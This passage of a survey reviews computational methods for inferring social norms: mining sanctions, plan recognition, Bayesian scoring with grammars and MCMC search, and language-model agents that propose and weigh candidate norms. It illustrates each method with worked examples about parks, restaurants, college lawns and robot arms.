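With a threshold of 50 per cent the agent has four candidates, and at 100 per cent it still has three. Every offender in the example had eaten, so the agent cannot tell whether the punishers object to eating, to littering or to doing one after the other. In the earlier version of the method, Savarimuthu and colleagues counted a single event only if it came immediately before the sanction. Eating's share of the same ten windows is then 30 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold. But this rules out eating only because of when the punishers happened to react, and a slow punisher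 could make walking look like the offence.

The agent could do better by looking at the people whom nobody punishes. Some visitors to the park eat and then take their rubbish to a bin. If nobody ever yells at them, eating is probably allowed. The method for prohibitions mines only the windows that end in a sanction, so the agent has to settle the matter by asking.

The main test had 100 agents, of whom 50 never littered, 46 did, and four never littered and sometimes punished litterers with a rebuke. One agent found seven candidate norms at a threshold of 25 per cent, five at 50 and three at 100. Agents then asked others which candidate was the actual norm. It took 91 rounds for every agent to identify it when they could ask only the four punishers, but seven when they could ask anyone who already knew it. Each figure comes from a single sample run, but the gap is easy to understand because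 many other agents can soon pass on what the punishers told them.

Much of this success therefore depends on testimony. The paper's defence is that a newcomer who has narrowed down the possibilities can ask a precise question, such as whether littering is forbidden here, instead of hearing every rule the group has. The newcomer is also slightly harder to mislead, although a liar can still confirm a norm that does not exist. Asking several agents, or littering and observing the response, could guard against this, but the simulation included neither.

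The agents also may not have been finding a norm in the full sense. At the start, four agents in a hundred hold a personal norm against litter. It becomes common knowledge because the others ask about it and pass it on. In a real park, an observer who took a few people's complaints for the view of the whole group would often be wrong.

### Obligations and the missing tip

Obligations are harder to infer from sanctions than prohibitions are, because the offence is a failure to act. For example, a waiter might shout at a customer who has ordered, eaten, paid and left. None of these actions is wrong, and there is no limit to the things the customer did not do, so the actions alone do not show which omission the waiter objected to.

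In a restaurant simulation from 2010, an observer works out which omitted action led to a sanction by comparing customers who were sanctioned with those who were not. The observer first finds sequences that are common before a sanction, such as paying and then departing. It then searches the unsanctioned visits for longer sequences that contain the same events. In the worked example, two of the six unsanctioned visits include paying and departing, and both have a tip in between. The candidates are therefore "pay, tip, depart" and "eat, pay, tip, depart", and the observer asks a neighbour whether customers must tip once they have paid. The observer doesn't have to consider every possible omission, because only things that unsanctioned customers did can become candidates. The method would still go wrong if all the tippers also did something else that the non-tippers did not, such as wait for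 a receipt.

The restaurant held 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. The observers' success depended heavily on the size of the window. Over 20 attempts with a window of one event, tipping was the only candidate once, one of several candidates 13 times, and missing six times. It was the only candidate in 55 per cent of attempts with a window of three and in 85 per cent with a window of five. These figures best show what mining can do by itself, because they describe the candidates before the observer asks anyone about them. A window of ten brought no further gain, because at most five events could precede a sanction in this restaurant. In a busier place, a long window would probably include many events unrelated to the offence.

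The results also depended on the method's two thresholds, one for what counts as common before sanctions and the other for what counts as common in the peaceful visits. With both at 100 per cent, the observer had nine candidates to check, and with both at 50 per cent it had 57. Agents that could see further or kept a longer record identified the norm sooner. An agent with a fixed memory of five time steps needed 99 attempts, while one that lengthened its memory after each failure needed 28.

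In another run, the waiters punished nobody between rounds 300 and 600. The agents rechecked their norms every 50 rounds, and by round 500 all of them had dropped the tipping norm, although the customers who tipped kept doing so. The waiters then resumed punishing, and by round 850 every agent had recovered the norm.

Whether agents should drop a norm when they no longer see sanctions depends on why the sanctions stopped. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two possible reasons: the punishers may have left, or everybody may have accepted the norm and be following it. In the second case, an agent that drops the norm can relearn it after being punished for a violation. This is tolerable for a norm such as tipping, but it would be a bad way to learn a rule whose first breach does serious harm.

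### Learning from people who comply

Oren and Meneguzzi designed a method for groups in which hardly anyone violates norms. It infers norms from what people always do, or always avoid, when their plans would have allowed something else, and it does not use sanctions as evidence.

The method needs a plan library, which lists the ways of carrying out each task. For example, travelling might involve buying a ticket, getting to the airport and flying, and the agent might get to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. The observer uses plan recognition to work out which larger task a sequence of observed actions belongs to. A planner then lists the other ways the agent could have reached the same goal from the same starting point.

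In the earlier example of an imagined ban on passing through London, the observer sees somebody fly from Aberdeen to Paris via Amsterdam. The library also contains a route through London.

- Amsterdam goes down as a possible obligation, because the traveller went there, and cannot be forbidden.
- London goes down as a possible prohibition, because the traveller could have gone there and did not.
- If the next traveller goes by way of Brussels, Amsterdam can no longer be obligatory.
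- If anyone ever goes by way of London, the observer strikes out the ban on London for good.

After many journeys, the observer should be left with the places that everybody visits and those that everybody avoids. It can then learn a ban that nobody has ever broken, which no method based on sanctions could do.

It also makes mistakes. After a few journeys, nearly everything that people did still looks compulsory. Some of these false obligations never go away. For example, if a college has only one gate, everybody will pass through it whether or not they must. A place that people can reach only by crossing forbidden ground will also look forbidden, but this does no harm to newcomers who keep the rules, because they could not get there either.

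A more serious problem is that the procedure treats every route to the goal as equally attractive, even though the newcomer knows about the potholes. If people avoid London because the fares are high, the newcomer will infer a ban. The constraint methods of Chou and colleagues guard against this by counting only the routes that would have been better than the one taken. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise the problem and leave it to future work.

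The experimental support is thin. In an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, a new agent watched others drive from place to place. Some norms required or forbade visits to certain points, and others banned manoeuvres such as left turns. The new agent identified the required and forbidden places and actions when every driver obeyed every norm, but it inferred many false obligations when it had seen only a few journeys. No error rates are reported. The trial used a simpler version of the method, in which a norm applied to a whole journey rather than to a particular task within it.

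The method fails when agents violate norms, because a single breach permanently removes a true norm from the observer's list. If one journey in 50 breaches the ban on London, the chance that the ban is still on the list after 100 journeys is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. The observer needs to watch many journeys to eliminate false obligations, but each extra journey increases the risk of losing true norms. Unless breaches are very rare, no number of journeys will remove the false obligations and keep the true norms.

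Oren and Meneguzzi propose replacing the strict rule with a count. The observer would record how often behaviour did and did not fit each possible norm, and would keep the norm if the ratio passed a threshold. They did not test this version, and the published procedure seems flawed because it never adds to the count against an obligation, so one performance of an act would be enough to suggest that the act is compulsory. That looks easy to fix, but a harder problem is that the observer needs a pair of counters for every possible norm. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, judge that this takes too much memory to be practical.

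In *A Bayesian approach to norm identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) conclude that looking for sanctions works poorly where people mostly comply, that plan recognition works poorly where people often offend, and that neither works well in ordinary groups, where people do some of each. Their team included the developers of both methods, which gives some weight to their criticism. They combine the two kinds of evidence in one calculation.

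### Predicting disapproval without a list of rules

The mining and planning methods both produce a rule that a person could read, such as "do not litter". An agent could instead learn to predict which acts the group will punish, without stating the rule.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. Each agent learns separately, except that it can see every sanction in the population. It has a classifier, a program that sorts the behaviour it observes into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes.

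Norms emerged in populations of these agents, and the study examined when this left the population better off. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, describe the process as a bandwagon. Once some agents punish an act, others learn to class it as disapproved and punish it too. A sanction in this system is therefore both evidence for the norm and partly a cause of it, and an accidental pattern of early punishments could in principle become a rule. Unlike the visitor, these agents are making the norm while they learn it, so there is no settled rule to check their answers against.

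Two further objections apply to newcomers in general. Sarkar and colleagues point out that sanctions are often private, so a newcomer may see too few to train a classifier. Alcaraz notes that penalties can teach an agent to behave well in complex surroundings but don't guarantee what it has learned. If all the litterers it saw punished were standing by the fountain, the classifier may have learned to flag dropping things near water.

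Sarkar and colleagues studied this problem using agents driven by the language model GPT-4, with a newcomer joining an established group. They wanted to give the newcomer normative competence, by which they mean the ability to recognise a group's norms and the institutions behind them, and to comply and sanction accordingly. Their set-up relies heavily on what they call a classification institution, a source such as a court or village elder that declares which acts deserve punishment. The newcomer only has to find out whose declarations the group enforces, rather than invent a rule.

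The simulated village, Skymeadow, grows five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should pick. The other villagers follow a fixed script and criticise anyone who picks the wrong one. The newcomer's only instruction is to be a good citizen.

The normative module has the newcomer check whether the community would criticise an act it is considering, and whether the chieftain would. The module keeps a weight for each chieftain and adjusts it with the Weighted Majority Algorithm, a standard procedure that lowers the weight of a source whose predictions fail, so a chieftain whom everybody ignores soon loses influence over what the newcomer does.

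In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples while the villagers picked something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With one villager present, the newcomer with the module still picked apples too often, and more so when there were more kinds of fruit to choose from. With five villagers, it almost stopped picking them. An agent without the module kept picking a high proportion of apples even though no one else did and the others criticised it. In the other experiment, there were several chieftains, and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module picked that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every condition. Without the module, the agent often failed to settle on the right fruit, especially in small communities.

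Each condition had only three runs, and the village was easy to learn in because the villagers never disagreed or made exceptions. More importantly, their criticism could include the reason for it, as when one villager reproaches a neighbour for disobeying a named chieftain. A newcomer in Skymeadow could therefore be told what a criticism meant, whereas the park agents had to infer the meaning of a yell. The module also has no input when no one announces the rules, as is usual with social norms.

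Later tests have been harder. In Li and colleagues' *NormGym*, the red cross does not identify the offence and there is no chieftain to follow. Language-model newcomers in *NormGym* use the different kinds of evidence unevenly. These tests do not show how well the 2024 module would work under the same conditions, or whether a newer model would still need it in Skymeadow.

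## Where candidate norms come from

A newcomer that gets a red cross in *NormGym* knows that it has broken a rule. To work out which one, it has to compare the rules it has thought of, and Bayes' rule cannot add new ones. If the visitor to the college never considers that senior members may cross the lawn, more watching will not make that explanation probable. The posterior probabilities of the rules he did consider will still add up to one, so he can become confident in a wrong rule that fits better than the others.

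Designers have given programs candidate norms in three main ways. They have written out a fixed list, supplied a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of rules, or asked a language model to propose rules in ordinary words.

### Lists built from templates

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "never visit X" or "after visiting X, never visit Y". The program fills each gap in every possible way and treats the resulting sentences as its hypotheses. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* describes a 2016 experiment in which six templates for journeys on a network produced 1,932 possible norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's later simulation of shared norms uses a list of 68.

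When candidate norms are listed in advance by filling gaps in templates, the observer can update the odds of every candidate after each observation. But the list grows quickly with the number of gaps. On a network of 30 places, a template with one gap gives 30 norms, one with two gives 870, and one with three gives 24,360, if each gap takes a different place. Designers therefore keep templates short, which tends to exclude norms with several conditions or exceptions. For example, if the list includes a ban on crossing the lawn but no version that exempts senior members, an observer that sees a senior member cross can only count a violation or lower its belief in the ban.

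### Rules from a grammar

A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of instructions for building expressions piece by piece, with a probability attached to each choice. Here is a small one for the college, with invented probabilities:

- A norm is either "no norm" (0.5) or a prohibition (0.5).
- A prohibition consists of an action, a place and a condition.
- The action is walking (0.5) or playing ball games (0.5).
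- The place is all grass (0.6) or this lawn (0.4).
- The condition is "always" (0.8), or a kind of weather followed by another condition (0.2).
- The weather is wet (0.5) or frosty (0.5).

Because a condition can contain another condition, the grammar generates infinitely many rules. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices gives each rule its prior:

| Rule | Prior |
|---|---|
| No norm | 0.5 |
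| No walking on any grass | 0.12 |
| No walking on this lawn | 0.08 |
| No walking on this lawn when it is wet | 0.008 |
| No walking on this lawn when it is wet and frosty | 0.0008 |

Each extra condition divides the prior by ten, so a preference for simple rules comes with the grammar.

Cranefield and Dhiman wrote a grammar for the robot arm that moves coloured blocks between zones. The grammar generates an obligation or a prohibition, with or without a permission, and an obligation can depend on an arbitrarily long sequence of earlier moves. Its prior favours short conditions over long ones, and general terms such as "any colour" over specific ones.

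Someone has to decide in advance which features of the world a norm can mention, so a grammar that generates infinitely many norms can still omit the correct one. The grammar for the college has no term for senior members, so it cannot generate Selwyn's actual rule.

### Searching an endless set of rules

No program can score infinitely many rules one by one. Cranefield and Dhiman instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possibilities that should, in the long run, visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. They adapted the method from work by Saad and colleagues (2019) on generating computer programs that fit a set of data. It treats each rule as a tree, with the whole rule at the top and its parts as branches:

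1. Generate a starting rule from the grammar.
2. Pick one part of the current rule at random.
3. Remove that part and everything below it, and use the grammar to grow a new part of the same type. A place can become another place but not an action, so the new rule always makes sense.
4. Move to the new rule or stay with the old one, with a probability that depends on how well each explains the observations.
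5. Repeat many times, discard the early steps, and count how often each rule appeared.

For step 4, the program calculates a ratio *r*. With *h* for the current rule, *h′* for the proposed one and *e* for the observations,

*r* = [P(*e* | *h′*) / P(*e* | *h*)] × [*n*(*h*) / *n*(*h′*)] × [*w*(*h′*) / *w*(*h*)]

Here *n* is the number of parts in a rule, and *w* is a penalty weight. The chain moves to the new rule if *r* is 1 or more, and otherwise moves with probability *r*. The prior cancels out of the formula because the grammar also generates the proposals, so it seldom proposes a rule with a low prior.

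Suppose the visitor has seen three different walkers go round the lawn, and the chain has reached "no ball games on this lawn". With the earlier figures, the three detours have a probability of 0.0016 under that rule, the same as under no norm. If step 3 changes "ball games" to "walking", the probability rises to 0.993, about 640 times as high, and the chain moves to the new rule.

Suppose it has been raining all afternoon and the next proposal is "no walking on this lawn when it is wet". The old and new rules explain the detours equally well, but the old one has four parts and the new one six, so the chain accepts the new rule with probability 4/6. Such proposals are rare, because the grammar seldom generates a condition about weather.

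Cranefield and Dhiman added the weight *w*. A grammar generates many rules like the ban on ball games, which have no bearing on the task the observer is watching. Each explains the behaviour exactly as well as no norm does, so watching people walk gives no evidence for a ban on ball games, even if the college has one. Together, such rules can take up much of the search. The weight therefore multiplies the prior of each by 0.1. In the example, this reduces the chain's chance of accepting a step back to the ball-games rule from about 1 in 640 to 1 in 6,400.

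### The robot and the blocks

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to clear five blocks from part of a table, in any order, by putting each in one of three zones. The only norm was that, after placing a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, although a square block could go in zone 3 instead.

The likelihood depends on how many zones a rule allows. Without a norm, a block has a 1 in 3 chance of going into any particular zone. If a rule allows only one zone, an obedient robot always uses it, so each such move triples the rule's probability relative to no norm. The observer also knows what share of runs ignore the norm. If that share is one in ten, a run that breaks a rule still has a tenth of the probability it would have without any norm. A breach counts against the rule but does not eliminate it, as it would in Oren and Meneguzzi's method.

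Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs that ignored the norm from 0 to 55 per cent, with three trials at each level and ten chains of 4,800 steps per trial. Up to 25 per cent, the search could identify the true norm, or one with the same effect, as the rule with the highest posterior. At 25 per cent and above, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm, and at the higher levels some trials never found the true norm or an equivalent.

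They also measured how an observer would behave if it adopted the rule that appeared most often. Some of the results were:

| Runs that ignored the norm | Behavioural precision | Behavioural recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.920 | 0.974 |
| 10% | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| 25% | 0.839 | 0.939 |
| 35% | 0.773 | 0.878 |
| 55% | 0.816 | 0.938 |

The norm was easy to obey by accident, which may help explain why the observer scored so well even though it often had the wrong rule. The norm applies only after a red block goes into zone 1. If one of the five blocks was red, a robot that placed blocks at random would comply in 82 to 91 per cent of runs, depending on how often a square block came next. With two red blocks, the range would be 68 to 84 per cent. The paper does not make this comparison, and it tested only one norm in this setting. The fact that the search found such an intricate rule at all is stronger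 evidence for the method than the scores are.

The count of each rule's appearances is reliable only if the chains have run long enough. Chains that start from very different rules should eventually visit each rule as often as one another. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, a standard test, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should fall towards 1 as the chains get longer.

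The test needs a distance between rules, so Cranefield and Dhiman list all the subtrees in each rule and measure how much the two lists differ. For example, "no walking on this lawn" and "no walking on any grass" have the same subtrees for action and condition, but different ones for the place and for the rule as a whole. To start the chains far apart, Cranefield and Dhiman generate ten times as many starting rules as they need and keep the most unusual.

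The chains failed the test, with the statistic rising on average from 1.05 to 1.24 as the length of chain examined grew from 50 steps to 1,200. Cranefield and Dhiman conclude that the chains may need to be longer, but that they still work as a way of searching. The program can multiply the prior by the likelihood for any rule that a chain visits, however rarely, and compare the result with those of other rules. An observer can therefore pick the best rule found so far, but it can't rely on the chains to judge how confident to be in that rule.

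On the 2016 travel problem, where the list of 1,932 norms contained all the true ones, searching the grammar brought no clear benefit. When 1 per cent of behaviour ignored the norms, the list method had a behavioural precision of 65 per cent and recall of 96 per cent, compared with 68 and 90 per cent for the search. When 30 per cent did, the search was about 7 per cent worse on precision and 5 per cent worse on recall. A short list works well if it contains the true norms, but an observer in an unfamiliar group can't know that its list does.

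### Rules in words

A language model needs no template or grammar to propose norms, and its training text covers senior members, wet lawns and many other things that a norm might mention. Early models were not very good at using this information. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) gave them two ways for a character to reach the same goal, one acceptable and one not, and asked for the norm that explained the difference. In one story, a man tires out his dog by walking her either on a leash or off it.

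The best model almost always wrote a coherent norm, but human judges gave its norms an average relevance of 0.69 to 0.74 out of 1, depending on how much of the story it saw. Emelin and colleagues call this quite low. The norms were also vaguer and more repetitive than those people had written. The result is dated, since the models are from 2019 and 2020. The task was easier in one respect than a newcomer's, because the model saw a good and a bad version of the same action side by side, which an observer seldom does.

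By 2024, researchers were using language models to propose norms during a simulation. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, ten agents driven by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spend two days around a café. Three start with norms and try to persuade the others. After the model turns an observation into a written thought, it is prompted again to find a conflict between two parties in that thought, consider whether preventing such conflicts requires a norm, and write one if so. The prompt excludes personal tastes, habits and instinctive reactions.

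The agent doesn't adopt the result straight away, because the researchers had noticed that the model sometimes wrote norms that did not match what had happened. A proposed norm has to pass four checks, each of them another question to the model:

- Does it agree with the thought or conversation it came from?
- Is it new to the agent?
- Has the model correctly labelled it as a description of what people do or as a statement of what they ought to do?
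- Is it free of conflict with the norms that the agent already holds?

A proposal that fails any check stays in the agent's database but has no effect on its plans.

Three norms spread in all five runs of the simulation: no smoking indoors, being quiet in public and tipping after meals. One habitual smoker, Carlos, adopted the smoking rule at 9.17 on the first morning, after two other agents had objected to his cigarettes. On the second day he reminded someone else of it. His case shows how quickly an agent can adopt a norm when others state it, but gives little evidence of whether the agent could have inferred the norm by watching.

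Thirty human evaluators each followed one agent through its two days and rated the architecture 5.63 out of 7 overall. They gave lower ratings to its extraction of norms from observation (5.13) and to the checks (5.14). They complained that agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of drawing a norm from it.

The architecture has deeper problems as a method of identifying norms. Its prompt has the agent consider whether a norm is needed, as a rule designer would, but a newcomer has to find out whether the group already has one. No agent in the simulation began with the norm "Maintain a healthy environment", yet it spread, so the first agent to write it down recorded a norm that nobody held.

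None of the four checks compares a proposal with what the rest of the group does, either. The fourth could prevent learning, because an agent that arrives with a rule from its last group would reject a contrary local one. Once an agent has collected enough norms, it merges related ones into a more general norm and switches off the originals. In the paper's example, a ban on photography in public toilets and a rule about being considerate become a norm of respecting personal boundaries and comfort. A newcomer who remembered only the general norm might still take photos there.

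Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024), in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, propose building on Carlos's ability to learn from objections. They point out that training a model on a set of norms fixes those norms, although a group's norms may change. Their agent would notice when somebody tells it off, infer the rule behind the reprimand and store that rule in memory. They report no experiment to show how often the inferred rule would be right.

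### Weighing the proposals

A language model can also help to weigh its own proposals. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), the model first lists hypotheses, typically 20, about what a person wants. At each step, in a separate query for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely every available action would be if that hypothesis were true. When the person acts, an ordinary calculation outside the model uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

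In the first test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant to see whether a Japanese one is open, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that they prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. Using estimates from GPT-4o, the method gave this ranking a posterior probability of 48 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1 per cent when asked for the answer directly, and 12 per cent when asked to work through all the steps in a single prompt. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the method gave the same ranking 0.3 per cent.

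A second test compared seven language models with an exact Bayesian calculation over ten walks. The method's answers correlated with the exact ones for all seven models, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o. No model's direct answers correlated significantly with the exact ones. When the language models had to do the final calculation themselves, only the stronger ones did it adequately.

In the last, more open-ended test, Carol wants to know what food her colleague Alice likes and watches her choose a meal four times, but illness or a lack of options decides three of the choices. The method gave 37 per cent to two of Alice's true preferences, Thai and Indian food. Direct prompting gave them 5 per cent and mostly led to the conclusion that she liked plain or comforting food. Recognising forced choices also matters when inferring norms, because such choices are not evidence of a rule.

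All these models are now old, so the margins over direct prompting may not hold for current ones. Whichever model is used, the division of labour also makes it possible to check the reasoning. If a conclusion looks wrong, a person can read the list of hypotheses and the estimated probabilities to find the mistake.

Gelpí and colleagues infer one person's preferences, and their method would need several changes to infer a group's norms. Each hypothesis would have to apply to everyone in the setting while allowing for individual tastes. If hypotheses covered only individuals, an observer who saw three people walk around the lawn would conclude that three people dislike grass. The hypotheses would also need to include "no norm" and ordinary explanations such as waterlogging. And the model would have to estimate how onlookers would react under each hypothesis, because a rebuke or silence is also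 evidence.

The model would also have to propose norms after seeing something surprising, and propose more whenever all the existing hypotheses predicted badly. In Alice's case, it wrote its hypotheses from background information before she had chosen anything. That is reasonable for food, but nobody would guess in advance that a debating community requires a certain symbol in every message. Gelpí and colleagues suggest a related improvement, in which the program keeps a small set of hypotheses and revises it as evidence comes in. But a rule written to explain some observations is bound to fit them, so the observer should test it on behaviour the model had not seen when it wrote the rule.

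These changes would require more queries. With twenty hypotheses and ten walkers, evaluating one decision per walker already takes 200 queries, and combining each hypothesis with five possible tastes would take 1,000. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may generate stereotyped hypotheses. For norms, these might include customs that the training text associates with people of a group's nationality or religion. Bayes' rule could correct this only if the list also contained a better hypothesis.

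The probabilities can come from a planning program instead of the language model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use the language model to write a formal description of the surroundings and of what the agent might want. A planning program then uses the Boltzmann rule to work out what a fairly rational agent would do. They tested this on puzzles in which players collect keys to open doors, with rule changes described in words, such as requiring two keys for each door. The system matched human judgements about the players' goals much better than a version in which the language model made the final inferences.

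The instructions for these puzzles state the rules, whereas a newcomer has to infer them. The approach should still carry over, because a program could write each candidate norm into the description and use the planner to predict how people would behave under it. The predictions would follow from stated costs and goals, but they would be wrong if the model misdescribed the place. Ying and colleagues discard descriptions that fail to run, but this check would not catch a description that runs but omits the pond.

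### Does a norm have to be a rule?

All these methods look for a rule that somebody could write down. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) argues that people mostly follow norms differently, by completing patterns much as a language model continues a text. In this theory, someone at the edge of the lawn in effect asks what a person like them does in a place like this, and answers from long experience without weighing the drawbacks.

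In this theory, some norms are explicit, such as laws, which people can state and consciously apply, but implicit norms guide most social behaviour. For example, people from the same culture agree about who is standing too close in conversation, but can't give a precise rule for it. Leibo and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment in which a distracting mental task removed the effects of rationalisation on moral judgements but left the judgements in place. They think this suggests that the judgements did not depend on the reasons people give for them.

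If they are right, an observer could search a grammar forever without finding a sentence that captures the norm. It might do better to learn from examples which actions people accept, as Vinitsky and colleagues' sanction classifier does. Counting the rules it got right would then make little sense, but the behavioural versions of precision and recall would still work.

Leibo and colleagues also criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that people's preferences stay fixed. A person who prefers rock music one year and electronic music the next breaks that assumption. Pattern completion can produce a new preference from new memories and surroundings. The assumption matters more for an agent that lives in a group for years than for a visitor who watches a court for an afternoon.

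They claim that their theory explains everything that reward-seeking theories explain, with fewer assumptions. This seems too quick, because they measure assumptions by counting mechanisms. Pattern completion is a single mechanism, but it relies on a network that has absorbed a whole culture. The theory is also hard to test, because it can accommodate any behaviour given suitable training. Their claim that newcomers will adopt a group's existing norms is a conjecture, and they label it as one.

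The main argument for explicit rules is that they help a newcomer use a norm, for example by applying it in a new place. An agent that has learned "only senior members may walk on this lawn" can identify seniority as the fact to check when a stranger steps onto the grass. An agent that completes patterns may generalise just as well, but it may also respond to the wrong feature, such as the presence of a fountain, and nobody could detect the error by reading its norm.

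Rules are also easier to pass on. A newcomer who can put a candidate norm into words can ask the porter whether it is right. Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield want agents to be able to tell others about a norm, give evidence that it is in force and explain why they chose one action over another. People also need words to argue about norms, since a visitor who thinks the ban covers only wet days has to say so before anyone can correct him.

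Leibo and colleagues would reply that people often make up their reasons afterwards, so what members say about their norms may be a poor guide to what they do. That is a good reason not to rely on testimony alone. But a newcomer's rule can simply summarise what members accept and what they punish, and it is useful for as long as it predicts both, even if it matches nothing in their heads. A short sentence can do this for a ban on walking on the grass, but the newcomer would probably learn more about conversational distance from examples.

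A language-model agent can have both explicit norms, such as a written rule in its prompt, and implicit norms, which are habits that training has left in its weights. Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms to override explicit ones when the two conflict, and compare this with the finding that retraining a model changes its behaviour more reliably than instructing it does. If that holds for newcomers, an agent could infer the right norm and write it down correctly but still break it.

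## Ranking rival norms

A visitor to a college who sees three people walk around a lawn in the rain, instead of across it, may consider several rules. The college may forbid walking on any grass, on this lawn, or on this lawn when it is wet. To choose between them, he has to weigh how well each rule predicts what he saw, how simple it is, and how much better it predicts than the hypothesis that there is no norm.

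Bayes' rule combines all three. For a candidate norm *h* and a series of separate observations *e*,

ln odds(*h*) = ln prior odds(*h*) + Σ [ln P(*e* | *h*) − ln P(*e* | no norm)]

The odds compare a candidate norm *h* with "no norm". The designer can favour simple rules by giving them higher priors. An observation raises the odds only if it is more probable under *h* than under "no norm".

### Broad and narrow rules

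The table below uses the priors from the college grammar and the earlier figures for detours. Its last two columns show two alternatives for the fourth observation, both made in the rain at another lawn of the same size.

| Rule | Prior odds | After three detours round this lawn | Then a detour round another lawn | Or a crossing of another lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No walking on any grass | 0.24 | 154 | 1,320 | 0.39 |
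| No walking on this lawn | 0.16 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| No walking on this lawn when it is wet | 0.016 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The three detours multiply every rule's odds by about 640, so they leave the rules in their original order. The broad rule ranks first only because the grammar gives "all grass" a higher probability than "this lawn". To distinguish these two rules, the visitor has to watch another lawn. He would learn more from a crossing there than from a detour, since a crossing divides the broad rule's odds by about 400, while a detour multiplies them by only 8.6. To test whether the rule depends on the weather, he has to come back on a dry day.

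Rules can also cover a broad or narrow group of people. Suppose half the people who cross the lawn are senior members, and the porter shouts at six people, all of them students. If the rule covered everyone and he enforced it evenly, the probability that all six would be students is 1 in 64. The shouting therefore favours a rule that covers only students by 64 to 1. It would favour neither rule if the porter could see only the students' end of the court.

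*Rational learners and parochial norms* proposes that people use similar statistical reasoning to learn who a norm applies to. The rival view is that people assume from an early age that a group's customs bind only its own members. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* studies the same inferences with experiments and a Bayesian model.

### Scoring each norm against "no norm"

The 2016 method of Cranefield and colleagues, which combines evidence from compliance and sanctions, ranks norms about journeys through a network of places. Its language has six kinds of norm:

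| Norm | Meaning |
|---|---|
| eventually(*n*) | The journey must include *n* |
| never(*n*) | The journey must not include *n* |
| next(*c*, *n*) | Anyone who reaches *c* must go straight to *n* |
| not next(*c*, *n*) | Anyone who reaches *c* must not go straight to *n* |
| eventually(*c*, *n*) | Anyone who reaches *c* must visit *n* at some later point |
| never(*c*, *n*) | Anyone who reaches *c* must not visit *n* afterwards |

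Every candidate starts with the same odds of 0.5 against "no norm", so this ranking has no preference for simple rules.

The method uses odds because a group can hold more than one of the candidate norms at once. Suppose a traveller can get from *a* to *d* only through *b* or *c*. A ban on going from *a* to *b* then has the same effect as an obligation to go from *a* to *c*, and a group could hold both. The candidates' probabilities therefore need not add up to one. Odds avoid this problem because each calculation compares only one candidate with "no norm".

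The observer also needs a model of how travellers choose. In this one, a traveller lists all the routes to the goal and decides whether to comply with the norm. One who complies picks at random from the routes that the norm allows, and one who doesn't picks at random from all of them. If a share *k* of travellers comply,

P(route | norm) = *k* × P(route | complies) + (1 − *k*) × P(route | ignores the norm)

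A norm's odds also depend on the sanctions observed. In the experiments, others notice a breach with probability 0.99 and sanction a breach they have noticed with probability 0.99. After any step there is also a 0.01 chance of a sanction unrelated to the norms, for example out of malice. A breach is therefore sanctioned with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98, compared with 0.01 for a step that breaches no norm. When a step would breach a candidate norm, a sanction multiplies that norm's odds by 98, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.02.

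### Two journeys

Take the traveller going from *a* to *d*, and the candidate norm never(*b*). Without a norm, each route has a probability of 0.5. If 1 per cent of travellers ignore norms, the route through *c* has a probability of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995 under the ban, and the route through *b* has 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dividing by 0.5 gives factors of 1.99 and 0.01, which the observer then multiplies by the factor for a sanction or for silence:

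| Observation | Effect on the odds if 1% ignore norms | Effect if 30% ignore norms |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through *c*, no sanction | × 1.99 | × 1.70 |
| Goes through *b*, sanction at *b* | × 0.98 | × 29.4 |
| Goes through *b*, no sanction | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 |

Suppose the observer sees one traveller go through *c* unpunished and another punished for going through *b*. If 1 per cent of travellers ignore norms, the final odds of the ban against "no norm" are 0.5 × 1.99 × 0.98 = 0.98, slightly favouring "no norm". If 30 per cent ignore norms, the odds are 0.5 × 1.70 × 29.4 = 25 in favour of the ban. The punished breach barely changes the odds in the 1 per cent case because a breach is so unlikely under the ban that this offsets the evidence from the sanction.

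The timing of the sanction also matters. A ban on *b* and an obligation to visit *c* at some point allow the same single route, but a traveller who goes through *b* breaks the ban as soon as they reach *b*, and breaks the obligation only when they reach *d* without visiting *c*. If punishers react at once, as the method assumes, a sanction at *b* and no sanction at *d* favour the ban by about 4,900 to 1.

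Never(*b*) is still tied with the narrower norm not next(*a*, *b*). To separate them, the observer would have to see somebody enter *b* from somewhere other than *a*.

### Accuracy and number of observations

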